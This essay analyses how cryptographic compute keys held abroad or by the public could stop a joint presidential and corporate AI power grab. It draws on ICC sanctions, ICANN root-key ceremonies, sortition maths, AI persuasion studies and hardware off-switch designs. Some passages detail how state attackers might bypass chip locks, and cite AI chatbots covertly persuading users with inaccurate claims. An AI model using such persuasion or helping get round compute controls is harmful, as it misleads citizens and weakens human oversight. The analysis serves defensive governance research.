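Sanctions forbid Americans to do business with the people listed, and companies elsewhere often comply because they need American banks or customers. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, told Le Monde in 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026) reports that the wider sanctions have delayed payments to victims of crimes. A partner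 organisation also pulled out of a project to give victims medical care, delaying it by more than a year.

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that Khan had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. In September 2026 the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Microsoft had since stopped working with the court because of the sanctions (*Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США*, 2026). ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, dropped its contracts with the court the same month, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026).

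Reports about the court's software since October are hard to reconcile. ABC News writes that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies. But Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), citing a Dutch newspaper, describes a US Treasury licence with no end date, issued on the day of the sanctions, that lets American companies keep supplying the court with business software. If that account is right, the court can keep using American software for as long as the US government allows it. A keyholder in the same position would depend on permission from the government it was supposed to restrain.

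#### The response of the court and its members

The court has tried to become harder to cut off. In 2025 it announced it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. By September 2026 it had decided to stop using all IT systems from companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). Three of its judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them, as MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports.

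The International Criminal Court's member states moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague and cut it from 11 days to 8. Jimenez Martinez (2026) explains in *Governing Under Siege* that sanctions on the court's officials and visa restrictions on some delegations had made New York impractical. A body that held compute keys would face the same problem if it met or kept its offices in the state hosting the compute.

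Some members' support for the International Criminal Court has weakened. Seven countries announced in the year before the court's meeting that they were leaving, and Chad cited the United States as a reason. Van den Berg (2026) reports in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that several diplomats said privately that the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified". In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had jointly called for sitting heads of state to be exempt. If their three governments had to approve the use of AI chips, they might be just as reluctant to let an international body stop a head of state.

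So far the ICC's members have not adopted the American demands, though on 7 December they unanimously approved talks with Washington. A group of up to 11 states will lead the talks but cannot make decisions for the other members (The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026)). The Express Tribune also reports that judges have closed the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have looked at American troops. The sanctions may not have influenced that decision, since Khan had already set that part aside in 2021.

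#### Pressure on a keyholder

The court was still working 22 months after the first sanctions. Officials facing a joint power grab might need to hold out for only a few weeks, though a president seizing power would probably threaten them with worse than closed bank accounts.

Sanctions would also achieve less against a keyholder than against the ICC. The ICC has to issue warrants, hold trials and pay victims, so paralysing it gives Washington much of what it wants. But if chips stop without the keyholder's signature, it can block a power grab by doing nothing. Freezing its accounts and cutting off its email would leave the plotters' chips idle. The plotters would have to frighten its officials into signing or persuade the member states to replace them.

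But lawful computing jobs would stop as well, so many people who knew nothing of the power grab might support a president who demanded a way to run the machines without the international body.

### The keys to the internet's root zone

People chosen from around the world already help to control one important cryptographic key, the root key for the internet's domain name system. ICANN, a Californian non-profit organisation, looks after this key. The domain name system turns names into numerical addresses, and the root zone is the list at the top of it. ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains how digital signatures protect this list from tampering. The root key signs a second, working key, which signs the list, so that computers anywhere can check that nobody has altered it.

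ICANN keeps the equipment at two sites, both in the United States. It held signing ceremonies in Culpeper, Virginia, in April 2026 (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026)) and in El Segundo, California, in August 2026 (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026)). ICANN usually holds four ceremonies a year and broadcasts them live. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the American company Verisign prepares the working keys in advance, and its staff attend along with ICANN's, outside auditors and the independent experts who act as holders.

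Under the arrangement ICANN set up in 2010, each of the two sites has seven of these experts, called crypto officers, and at least three must take part before the equipment will sign. Seven other people hold shares of a recovery key, and five of them must cooperate to restore the root key from a backup. ICANN selects all 21 holders, who may not work for ICANN, Verisign or the US Commerce Department.

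The system shows that holders from many countries can run a shared key reliably for years. One holder wrote on the blog of LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, that a ceremony was the first in two years with no departures from the script, which gives an idea of how closely the participants follow it.

However, ICANN designed the thresholds to keep the internet running, so it is hard for officers to block a signing. Each site has seven officers and needs only three, so blocking one site takes five refusals, and blocking both takes ten. Refusals would also take months to have an effect, because the keys are signed in advance. The August 2026 ceremony covered October to December, so a walkout the next day would have changed nothing until about the end of the year. The officers' job is to check that everyone follows the procedure, not to judge what the internet is used for. No American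 president has tried to make them sign something they opposed, so it is unknown whether they could resist one.

Their physical control is weak too. Each crypto officer carries a metal key to a deposit box inside the American site, and the box contains the smartcards that activate the equipment. When a lock jammed at El Segundo in February 2020, locksmiths drilled into the safe, and the ceremony took place a few days late. That April, because of the pandemic, officers sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched remotely while the staff signed nine months' worth of working keys. Both were sensible emergency responses, but they show that people inside the building can manage without the holders there. Police with a court order could presumably drill into a safe too.

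The main protection against misuse of the internet's root zone is that network operators abroad check its signatures on their own computers. If the US government made a new root key, they could refuse to trust it. AI chips would lack this protection, because they would check their keyholders' signatures inside data centres that the host state's police can enter.

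## The view that the public must hold keys

Supporters of this view think the people should hold a key to any compute that someone could use to rule over them, because in a democracy presidents, judges and legislators all get their authority from the people. A president can tell voters that a foreign government or an international council has no right to switch off the country's computers, but it is much harder to say that about the voters themselves.

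The public's size would also help. A president can replace one judge or threaten one prime minister fairly quietly, but bribing or arresting a large part of the population would be expensive and obvious. Most citizens would gain nothing from a joint seizure of power. If designers could rely on them to refuse, the public would be the essential domestic keyholder, and a scheme that included it could work without foreign ones.

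Published proposals give compute keys to governments, regulators, auditors or international bodies. The three designs below, which give keys to the public, are extrapolations from work on citizens' assemblies, digital identity and cryptography. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is fairly close to them in spirit. It describes communities governing data, models and compute themselves, and borrows the economist Elinor Ostrom's principle that most people affected by a set of rules can take part in changing them. But its compute examples, such as Europe's shared EuroHPC supercomputers, give more people access to machines, while a key would let people refuse to let someone else's computing job run.

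### A panel drawn by lot

Ireland convened citizens' assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, and constitutional change followed, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) recounts. A panel with compute keys might work like this:

1. An independent office draws 101 adults at random and checks their identities.
2. The members' devices jointly create a key. Each member holds one share, and any 51 shares can produce a valid signature. *Proof-of-Useful-Work as Dual-Purpose Mechanism for Blockchain and AI* (2019) describes this kind of "threshold cryptosystem".
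3. The panel reads the description of a computing job and questions the company, its critics and independent experts.
4. Members who approve add their shares, and the chips start if at least 51 do.
5. After a few months a new panel takes over with a new key, which the old panel signs so that the chips will accept it.

The last step matters because an official who could tell the chips which panel was genuine could simply invent one.

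Identity checks have to stop anyone from entering the draw twice. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) suggests giving one digital token to each person who attends an in-person event, and drawing tokens using random numbers from a public source that no single party controls. Only the person holding a token can tell whose it is.

Blockchain systems already use secret draws. *Blockchain Trilemma Solver Algorand has Dilemma over Undecidable Messages* (2019) analyses one in which each participant privately computes whether they have a role, cannot know this in advance, and can prove it afterwards. Their chances depend on how much currency they own, so a citizens' version would have to give everyone the same chance. *A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023) proposes secret committees to confirm that an AI model's output is genuine,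 so that an attacker must identify the members before corrupting a majority. Those members are computers, but people who question witnesses together for a weekend will see one another's faces and could identify each other.

The panel could decide in days, or in hours if members were on call. But it would know only what witnesses told it, and for a classified job most of them might work for the president.

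#### How often the panel would approve

Suppose each panel member independently backs a request with a probability equal to the share of the population that backs it. If that share is 40%, the panel will produce about 40 signatures on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, and will reach the 51 needed for approval about 2% of the time. If persuasion raises public support to 55%, the average rises above 55 signatures and the panel approves about 84% of the time.

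Random selection protects well against bribery before the draw. In a country of 250 million adults, plotters who bribed 2.5 million of them at random would raise their chance of success from 2% to only about 3%. Bribing members after the draw works better: bribing 5 of the 101 raises the chance to about 7%, and bribing 10 raises it to about 19%. But a lottery doesn't protect against a change in public opinion, because a panel that accurately represents the public will reflect that change.

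Designers could require signatures from two thirds of the members, or 68 people. The panel would then approve a job with 55% public support only about 1% of the time, but it would also turn down about a quarter of lawful jobs that 70% of the public supported.

Real panels are less random than this. As *Maximally Random Sortition* explains, organisers invite a large random sample, most people decline, and an algorithm picks the panel from the volunteers, usually with quotas for characteristics such as age. Suppose 40% of the public backs the president's request, but these supporters are twice as likely as everyone else to volunteer. They then make up 57% of the pool, and a panel drawn from it approves the request about 93% of the time. A quota for political opinion could correct this if volunteers answered honestly.

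Members also drop out. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos and colleagues, 2025) says earlier research on selecting panels had not addressed this problem. With a fixed threshold of 51, every absence has the same effect as a refusal. A lawful job with 60% support passes about 98% of the time with everyone present, but only about 60% of the time if 15 members are missing. The panel therefore needs alternates, but whoever controls the list of alternates has a reason to get rid of members.

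### Shares spread across the population

A scheme could skip the panel and give a share of the key to a million people, or to every adult. Holders would get a notice on their phones with a public description of each job, and the chips would run it if enough people signed. It would be less important to keep holders' identities secret, because there would be too many people to pressure individually. But the scheme would depend more on identity checks, since an official who could register 100,000 imaginary citizens would control 100,000 shares.

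The main difficulty is that most people would not answer. With a million shares and a threshold of 500,001, if 600,000 people responded to a job, 83% of them would have to approve it, so lawful work would stall most weeks. If the designers lowered the threshold to 300,000 to prevent this, a president with 40% support could get a job approved by persuading three quarters of those supporters to sign, even if everyone else objected.

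Phones are also a poor place to store keys, because the people behind a joint power grab might use their AI to break into phones and collect hundreds of thousands of key shares without the owners noticing.

Organisations could hold the shares instead. *The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy* (2014) proposes that organisations such as a political party, a religious group, a professional college, a supreme court and a charity jointly control access to citizens' personal data, so that nobody can use it unless enough of them cooperate. A compute scheme could add trade unions, universities and farmers' associations. These bodies can afford secure hardware and someone to read the descriptions of compute jobs, and they answer within days, but a president can bribe or arrest their leaders.

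### A referendum before defined uses

A country could hold a referendum before certain major decisions about AI, though not on every computing job. The law might require a national vote before anyone used frontier AI for domestic policing, put an automated army under one person's command, or gave a single company more than half the country's AI chips. The government would publish the proposal, both sides would campaign, and the chips would allow the new use only after the election authority had signed the result.

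Identity checks and secret ballots already exist for elections, and a voter cannot easily prove to a policeman how they voted. The campaign would take weeks or months, which is acceptable for a rare decision. But it would have to be public, so secret defence work would need an exemption, which the plotters would claim for their own work. Somebody would also have to decide whether the voters' approval covered each later job.

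The chips would check only the election authority's signature, not the ballots, so that authority is the obvious target. It would be harder to capture the process if several bodies counted the votes separately and all had to sign. A vote can also approve a seizure of power, whether or not the count is honest. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte held a referendum in December 1851, less than three weeks after his coup in France, and the official result was over 90% in favour.

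### How far AI can move opinion

All three designs depend on how easily plotters could raise support, and researchers have run several large studies of AI persuasion since 2025. For the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models, most for under ten minutes. The average persuasive setup moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after the study's first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

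These are points on a scale, so a 15.9-point shift does not mean that 15.9% of people changed sides. A scheme's designers should worry more about where the effect came from. Two versions of the same model that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the predicted gain from using a hundred times as much compute. In a joint grab, the company controls that training. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive setups were also inaccurate, against 16% on average.

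People are harder to persuade about candidates they already know. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The chatbot shifted support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

A keyholder has to act as well as form an opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who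 already agreed. This is a problem for mass key-sharing with a low threshold, because a president would only need to get existing supporters to press a button.

#### Covert and open persuasion

In all of these experiments, participants were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot, let registered voters in three American states get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, views in this group had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot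 and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The hidden campaign was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The group as a whole was still slightly more likely to find its chatbot biased than people with an ordinary chatbot were. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to persuade.

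Starting from 40% support, the two results have very different consequences for a panel of 101:

| Persuasion | Public or panel support | Approval with a simple majority | Approval if two thirds must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2% | Almost never |
| Effect of eight covert weeks | 41% | 3% | Almost never |
| A 15-point rise | 55% | 84% | 1% |
| Effect of one open conversation | 61% | 99% | 11% |

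The covert figure seems the better guide for a population going about its daily life. A panel is more exposed, because its members have agreed to spend days on the subject the plotters want to discuss, and the plotters would need to reach only 101 people. If the panel used the company's own AI as an adviser, the company would already have the kind of conversation with members that the experiment had to pay for.

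Panels can hear the other side, which nobody presented to the participants in the one-sided conversations. A simple warning also helps. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), telling some of the 3,208 American participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present facts selectively cut the change in their beliefs by about half. Halving a 21-point shift would still leave support at just over 50%, and the panel would be about equally likely to decide either way. So a panel should probably have the two-thirds rule, an adviser from a rival company, and a strict limit on who may contact its members.

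### Holders who live under the president's police

A president who can threaten key holders may not need to persuade them. Most holders drawn from the public live in the host state, where they also have their families, jobs and bank accounts. If 40 members of a panel already support a request, the police need to frighten only 11 more into signing.

Arresting holders would not be enough, because a missing signature counts as a refusal. The police would need working shares and, if each device also required a password, the owners' cooperation. A final signature that showed only that enough members had agreed, and not which ones, would help because a member could promise to sign and then not do it. But this would not protect a member if an officer watched them sign, and automated surveillance could make such watching easy.

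Designers could choose or rotate the holders so that they were harder to reach, at some cost to the panel's claim to speak for the public:

| Holders | Protection against threats | Cost to legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Police have to find them first | Citizens cannot question them or easily check who they are |
| Rotating | Threats and bribes have to start again with each panel | Decisions may change with the luck of the draw |
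| Expatriate | The host state's police cannot visit them | They do not live with the results and are unlikely to be typical citizens |

Another, less obvious danger of rotation is that a president could resubmit a refused request to the next panel. If a new panel sits every week and each has a 2% chance of approving the request, the chance that at least one of 52 panels approves it is about 65%. A rule against resubmitting a refused job would help, but somebody would have to notice that a reworded request was the same one.

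Expatriates are citizens, so a president could not fairly call them a foreign power. The president could still cancel their passports or arrest their relatives, and the countries where they live could also pressure them. If, say, a third of a panel's members lived abroad, some shares would stay out of reach, but the members at home could approve a job without them unless approval required more than two thirds of the panel.

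### What crowds have done without keys

People have stopped seizures of power without cryptography, most recently in South Korea. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law at 10:28 pm on 3 December 2024. About 1,900 police officers blocked the National Assembly, and more than 200 soldiers entered around midnight, according to I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog. Before enough legislators had arrived to vote, Yoon ordered commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside".

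Some legislators climbed over the walls. Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th* reports that citizens held back soldiers and police outside while the legislators' aides fought to keep troops out of the chamber. At 1:02 am, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to lift martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it.

The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. It found, according to the translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), that the quick vote had been possible only because the public resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The vote alone might have achieved little. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952.

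Yoon also planned poorly. The criminal court that sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 took into account that the plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Both sides appealed, and the Seoul High Court is due to rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026)).

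Troops also entered the election commission's headquarters, took the staff's phones and recorded its computer systems. A president might begin an attack on a referendum the same way. Prosecutors also accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang that October to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. If North Korea had retaliated, a citizens' panel asked to approve emergency computing work would have seen a real military crisis and might well have signed.

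#### How often resistance succeeds

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, has compared violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. In Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth says that about half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded over the century studied, but only 33% in the eight years to about 2017. Violent campaigns did worse, with a success rate of 8% since 2010, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*.

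Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, criticised the comparison, objecting to how researchers had classified campaigns and adding cases they had left out, including some from the 19th century. In the revised data, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 48% of the time, close to Chenoweth's original figure, so the dispute is mostly about how much better they do than other kinds of campaign. Convergence, a magazine for organisers, notes that the advantage of nonviolence in the data depends on the size of the movement, so a campaign that stays small is unlikely to gain much from being peaceful.

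Chenoweth told the Belfer Center that a movement's size matters because large numbers can make the people a regime depends on change sides, as Serbia's security forces did after the disputed election of 2000. Peace Science Digest lists several possible reasons for the recent decline in movements' success, including governments' greater skill at preventing such defections, less experienced movements, and more violence at the edges of protests.

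#### If machines replace the staff

South Korea's escape and Chenoweth's average would not fully carry over to a state that AI systems had largely automated, because even a million protesters could not win over a police force of obedient robots. 80,000 Hours adds that a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would no longer need a productive, tax-paying population. It also worries that people might never gather to protest if the AI advisers they relied on told them nothing was wrong.

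However, automation is unlikely to reach every job at once. While people still repair power lines, guard data centres and deliver spare parts, a large movement could persuade some of them to stop. Ordinary resistance therefore has its best chance early in a joint power grab, although that is also when the public knows least about what is happening.

Public keys are meant to preserve some of that power after the staff have gone. If a panel refused to renew a cluster's operating licence, the effect could be much the same as when Serbia's security forces changed sides, but without a million people in the street. A crowd outside the panel's door might still help by keeping the police away until the licence ran out.

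## Whether a key held elsewhere can stop machines in the host state

An official in Tokyo or a citizens' panel can refuse to sign an approval for the chips to run, but the chips are in the host state, and so are the power supply, the engineers and the police who guard the building. Sceptics think that whoever has all of these will eventually run the chips without the signature, because they can take the machines apart and try again after every failure. Proponents answer that engineers can build chips that stop unless they receive fresh approval, and that soldiers in a data centre cannot produce a signature when the private key is abroad.

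Engineers have mostly discussed externally held keys as a defence against smugglers, thieves and treaty-breaking states. Any conclusion about how their designs would work against a joint power grab is an inference. That case is harder because the attackers would include the government that regulates the chip designer.

### Starting a job, stopping it and licensing it

With the simplest kind of key, keyholders approve a job only at its start. The chips check the signatures once and then run the job to the end. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests this for particular training runs. It suits training, which has a clear beginning and end, but a company can serve a finished model to users for months as a single job. If keyholders approved that job in January, the company might not need a new signature in June to give the president's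 staff sole use of the model.

A stop command would let the holders change their minds, but only if it reached the chips. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and can block the command. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that an attacker may try to intercept any external trigger.

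An operating licence avoids this problem because the chips stop working unless the key holders renew it. If the company and the executive cut the data centre off from the outside world, they also cut off the renewals they need. Petrie and colleagues describe an expiring licence as the only reliable remote off-switch.

| Kind of key | How a holder refuses | What happens if the plotters cut communications |
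|---|---|---|
| Approval to start a job | Withholds a signature | New jobs do not start, but running ones continue |
| Stop command | Sends a signed message | The chips keep running |
| Operating licence | Does not renew it | The chips stop when the licence runs out |

A licence also stops lawful work if a storm or cyberattack cuts the connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore suggests licences that last days, to allow time for repairs, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback.

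### How long the machines keep running

Whatever the length of a licence, plotters who act just after a renewal can use the chips for almost all of it.

A large cluster can do a lot of training before even a one-week licence expires. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, 100,000 of them would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in seven days. That is more than twice the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A three-month licence would allow about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a one-day licence about 3.5 × 10²⁴.

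The holders could issue daily licences without voting every day if each holder's computer signed every morning until the holder told it to stop. The drawback is that the holders would have to notice a power grab without being prompted, whereas a regular vote would make them look at what the cluster was doing.

How long a licence lasts also depends on what the chip counts. In Petrie's design, each licence adds to an allowance of operations, which the chip uses up as it works. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible measures, including clock time, energy and the amount of data moved to memory. An allowance of operations lasts longer on a chip that does little work, so designers who want a firm deadline would need to count time as well. Petrie's allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power,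 so plotters who moved chips to another building would need a new licence to use them.

A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so that 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000. Ma and colleagues simulated gentler limits on a model of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. They restricted the chip's use of its own fast memory, and the most effective limits made typical AI calculations about 80% slower while barely affecting the rest of the chip. Limits like these would suit a case where the key holders were unsure whether anything was wrong, but in a power grab they would leave the plotters with about a fifth of their computing power for such calculations.

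### Two ways to build the lock

Petrie's design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Every block controls some minor but necessary task, such as steering data left or right, and checks licences independently:

1. The block generates a random number that it has not used before and sends it out through the chip's owner.
2. Whoever issues licences signs that number with a private key and sends the signature back. This signature is the licence.
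3. The block checks the licence against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, and adds to its allowance.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its task, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The number is new each time, so an old licence will not work. The chip checks signatures with a public key, which cannot be used to make them, so it stores no secret that a thief could copy. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

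Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack, because a single success is enough for the attacker. Petrie wants to reverse this by making an attacker get past most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them.

The FlexHEG designs instead rely on the second processor in each chip's tamper-proof enclosure, called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through it, so it can do more than check a licence. For example, it could record how much compute a training run has used or prevent a finished model from leaving approved chips. If someone opens the enclosure, sensors wipe the secret keys inside and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

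Ansari considers the enclosure easier to strengthen because it has a single boundary to defend, but that boundary is a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip. The scattered blocks benefit from being numerous, but each is physically exposed, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against sophisticated attacks. Designers could use both, since Petrie lists enclosures as an additional defence for the blocks.

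In either design, the holders can use the kind of threshold cryptography described for a citizens' panel to combine their shares into one ordinary signature, so the chip checks only that signature and does not need to count votes. Petrie recommends that several parties control the signing key together, but leaves for future work licences that need several parties' consent. Petrie also recommends keeping backup copies of the key in several places, because losing it would permanently disable every chip. An outside holder would have to keep all the copies abroad, or the host state's police could seize one.

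### Attackers who own the building

How strong the lock must be depends on whether its attackers care about getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between attackers who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden and attackers who don't care if they are discovered. People planning a joint power grab would try to stay hidden at first and later stop caring.

Ansari argues that locks for AI chips need only show evidence of tampering, as the seals on nuclear material do, because inspectors can find the damage and other countries can respond. That is reasonable for a treaty between states, but in a power grab the executive could keep the inspectors out, and the plotters might already have taken power by the time anyone found a broken seal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that if attackers don't try to hide their tampering, the chip must disable itself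 before they get past the lock.

The designers do not claim to have achieved this. Petrie designs mainly against a secret private project with a billion dollars, and treats an open attack by a state as only the "ambitious" case. Aarne and Petrie expect that the first enclosures would not be perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access, so they would rely partly on random inspections.

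The proponents' best answer is that a state might bypass the lock on one chip but would struggle to do so on 100,000. Ansari thinks it economically implausible even for a very capable state to alter thousands of chips individually. If 50 teams of specialists could each unlock one chip a day, they would need 2,000 days, or more than five years, to unlock 100,000. A delay of even a few months could give courts, soldiers and foreign governments time to act.

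This answer fails if the plotters find a flaw that all the chips share, because they could then unlock the whole cluster almost as quickly as one chip. If they had exclusive use of the best AI, they would have unusually good help in looking for such a flaw. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block in every chip, with different cryptography, so that no single flaw opens them all. Nobody has tested whether that is enough.

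### When such chips could exist

Ansari rates hardware off-switches one step above multiparty control, as requiring research and development, which means that they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that the chips would take about 4 more years to become widespread. If work had begun in December 2026, the chips would be common five and a half to eight years later, between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

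*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. It allows one to four years to change the designs and the rest for new chips to replace old ones at the frontier. It set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies were planning to build so many data centres before 2030. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, but they too concede that mechanisms that need new hardware are not ready to deploy.

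Companies could move faster by changing firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip's own processors. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, new firmware might make existing chips require regular authorisation. But this would rely on the chips' limited physical security, and a determined state would be much more likely to defeat it.

By December 2026, companies had begun to check where chips were, a much more modest goal than stopping them remotely. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia was requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips. An industry association had called the bill's requirements "potentially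 infeasible". However, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could do it.

The bill requires far less than an operating licence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch. However, the bill would also order a study of further mechanisms, which could include a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia has said publicly that its chips contain no kill switches and that such switches are a bad idea.

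In a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster proposed time-limited chip licences and international cooperation on licensing. Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The technology would be close to what an outside holder needs, but the US government decides who gets a licence under export controls, so the president's side would hold the only key.

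*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption limits this kind of control more than technical feasibility does. That seems right about the politics of an outside veto, but it is too optimistic about the engineering. No one has built a prototype of a lock that would hold against the American government, though one that works against smugglers may be feasible fairly soon.

### Compute that no key covers

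A perfect lock would not affect chips that were made without it. If older chips provide 20% of the host state's computing power, the plotters keep that 20% after every licence has lapsed. Older chips are slower, so their share of computing power is smaller than their share of the chip count. If 20% of the chips were old and each did a third of a new chip's work, they would provide only about 8% of the computing power.

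Petrie cites Luke Emberson and David Owen's finding that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had a lock from a certain date, the unlocked share of computing power would fall to 20% after about 23 months and to 10% after about 33. But the old chips would remain, so their number matters as well as their share. O'Gara and colleagues say that training frontier AI typically took more than 100,000 H100s when they wrote, and plotters with that many unlocked chips could still train a model of that generation.

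Aarne and Petrie recommend registering old chips, inspecting them and recalling some to add the new hardware. They expect good coverage because a few companies own most of the chips and keep records for export controls. But they admit it would be hard to prove that a government had no secret data centres, and in a joint power grab that government would be one of the plotters.

#### Models that are already trained

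Leftover chips matter more because using a model takes much less compute than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or piece of a word, that the model learns from, while producing a token takes about two per parameter. Plotters with 1% of the training compute could therefore produce about 3% as many tokens as the model learned from.

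For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be 450 billion tokens. If an AI worker used a million tokens a day, this would be enough to run about 1,200 workers for a year. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the president's staff in the opening example could keep tracking opponents and studying election law on a small number of old chips. Adapting a model to a new task also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of the amount used for the original training, according to Ansari.

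Replacing a whole civil service or running millions of AI researchers would mean using models at scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that this still requires specialised chips, usually in large data centres. If the plotters lost 80% of their compute, they could run about 80% fewer copies of the same model. A key held elsewhere is therefore more useful against an AI workforce than against a small team with a dangerous tool.

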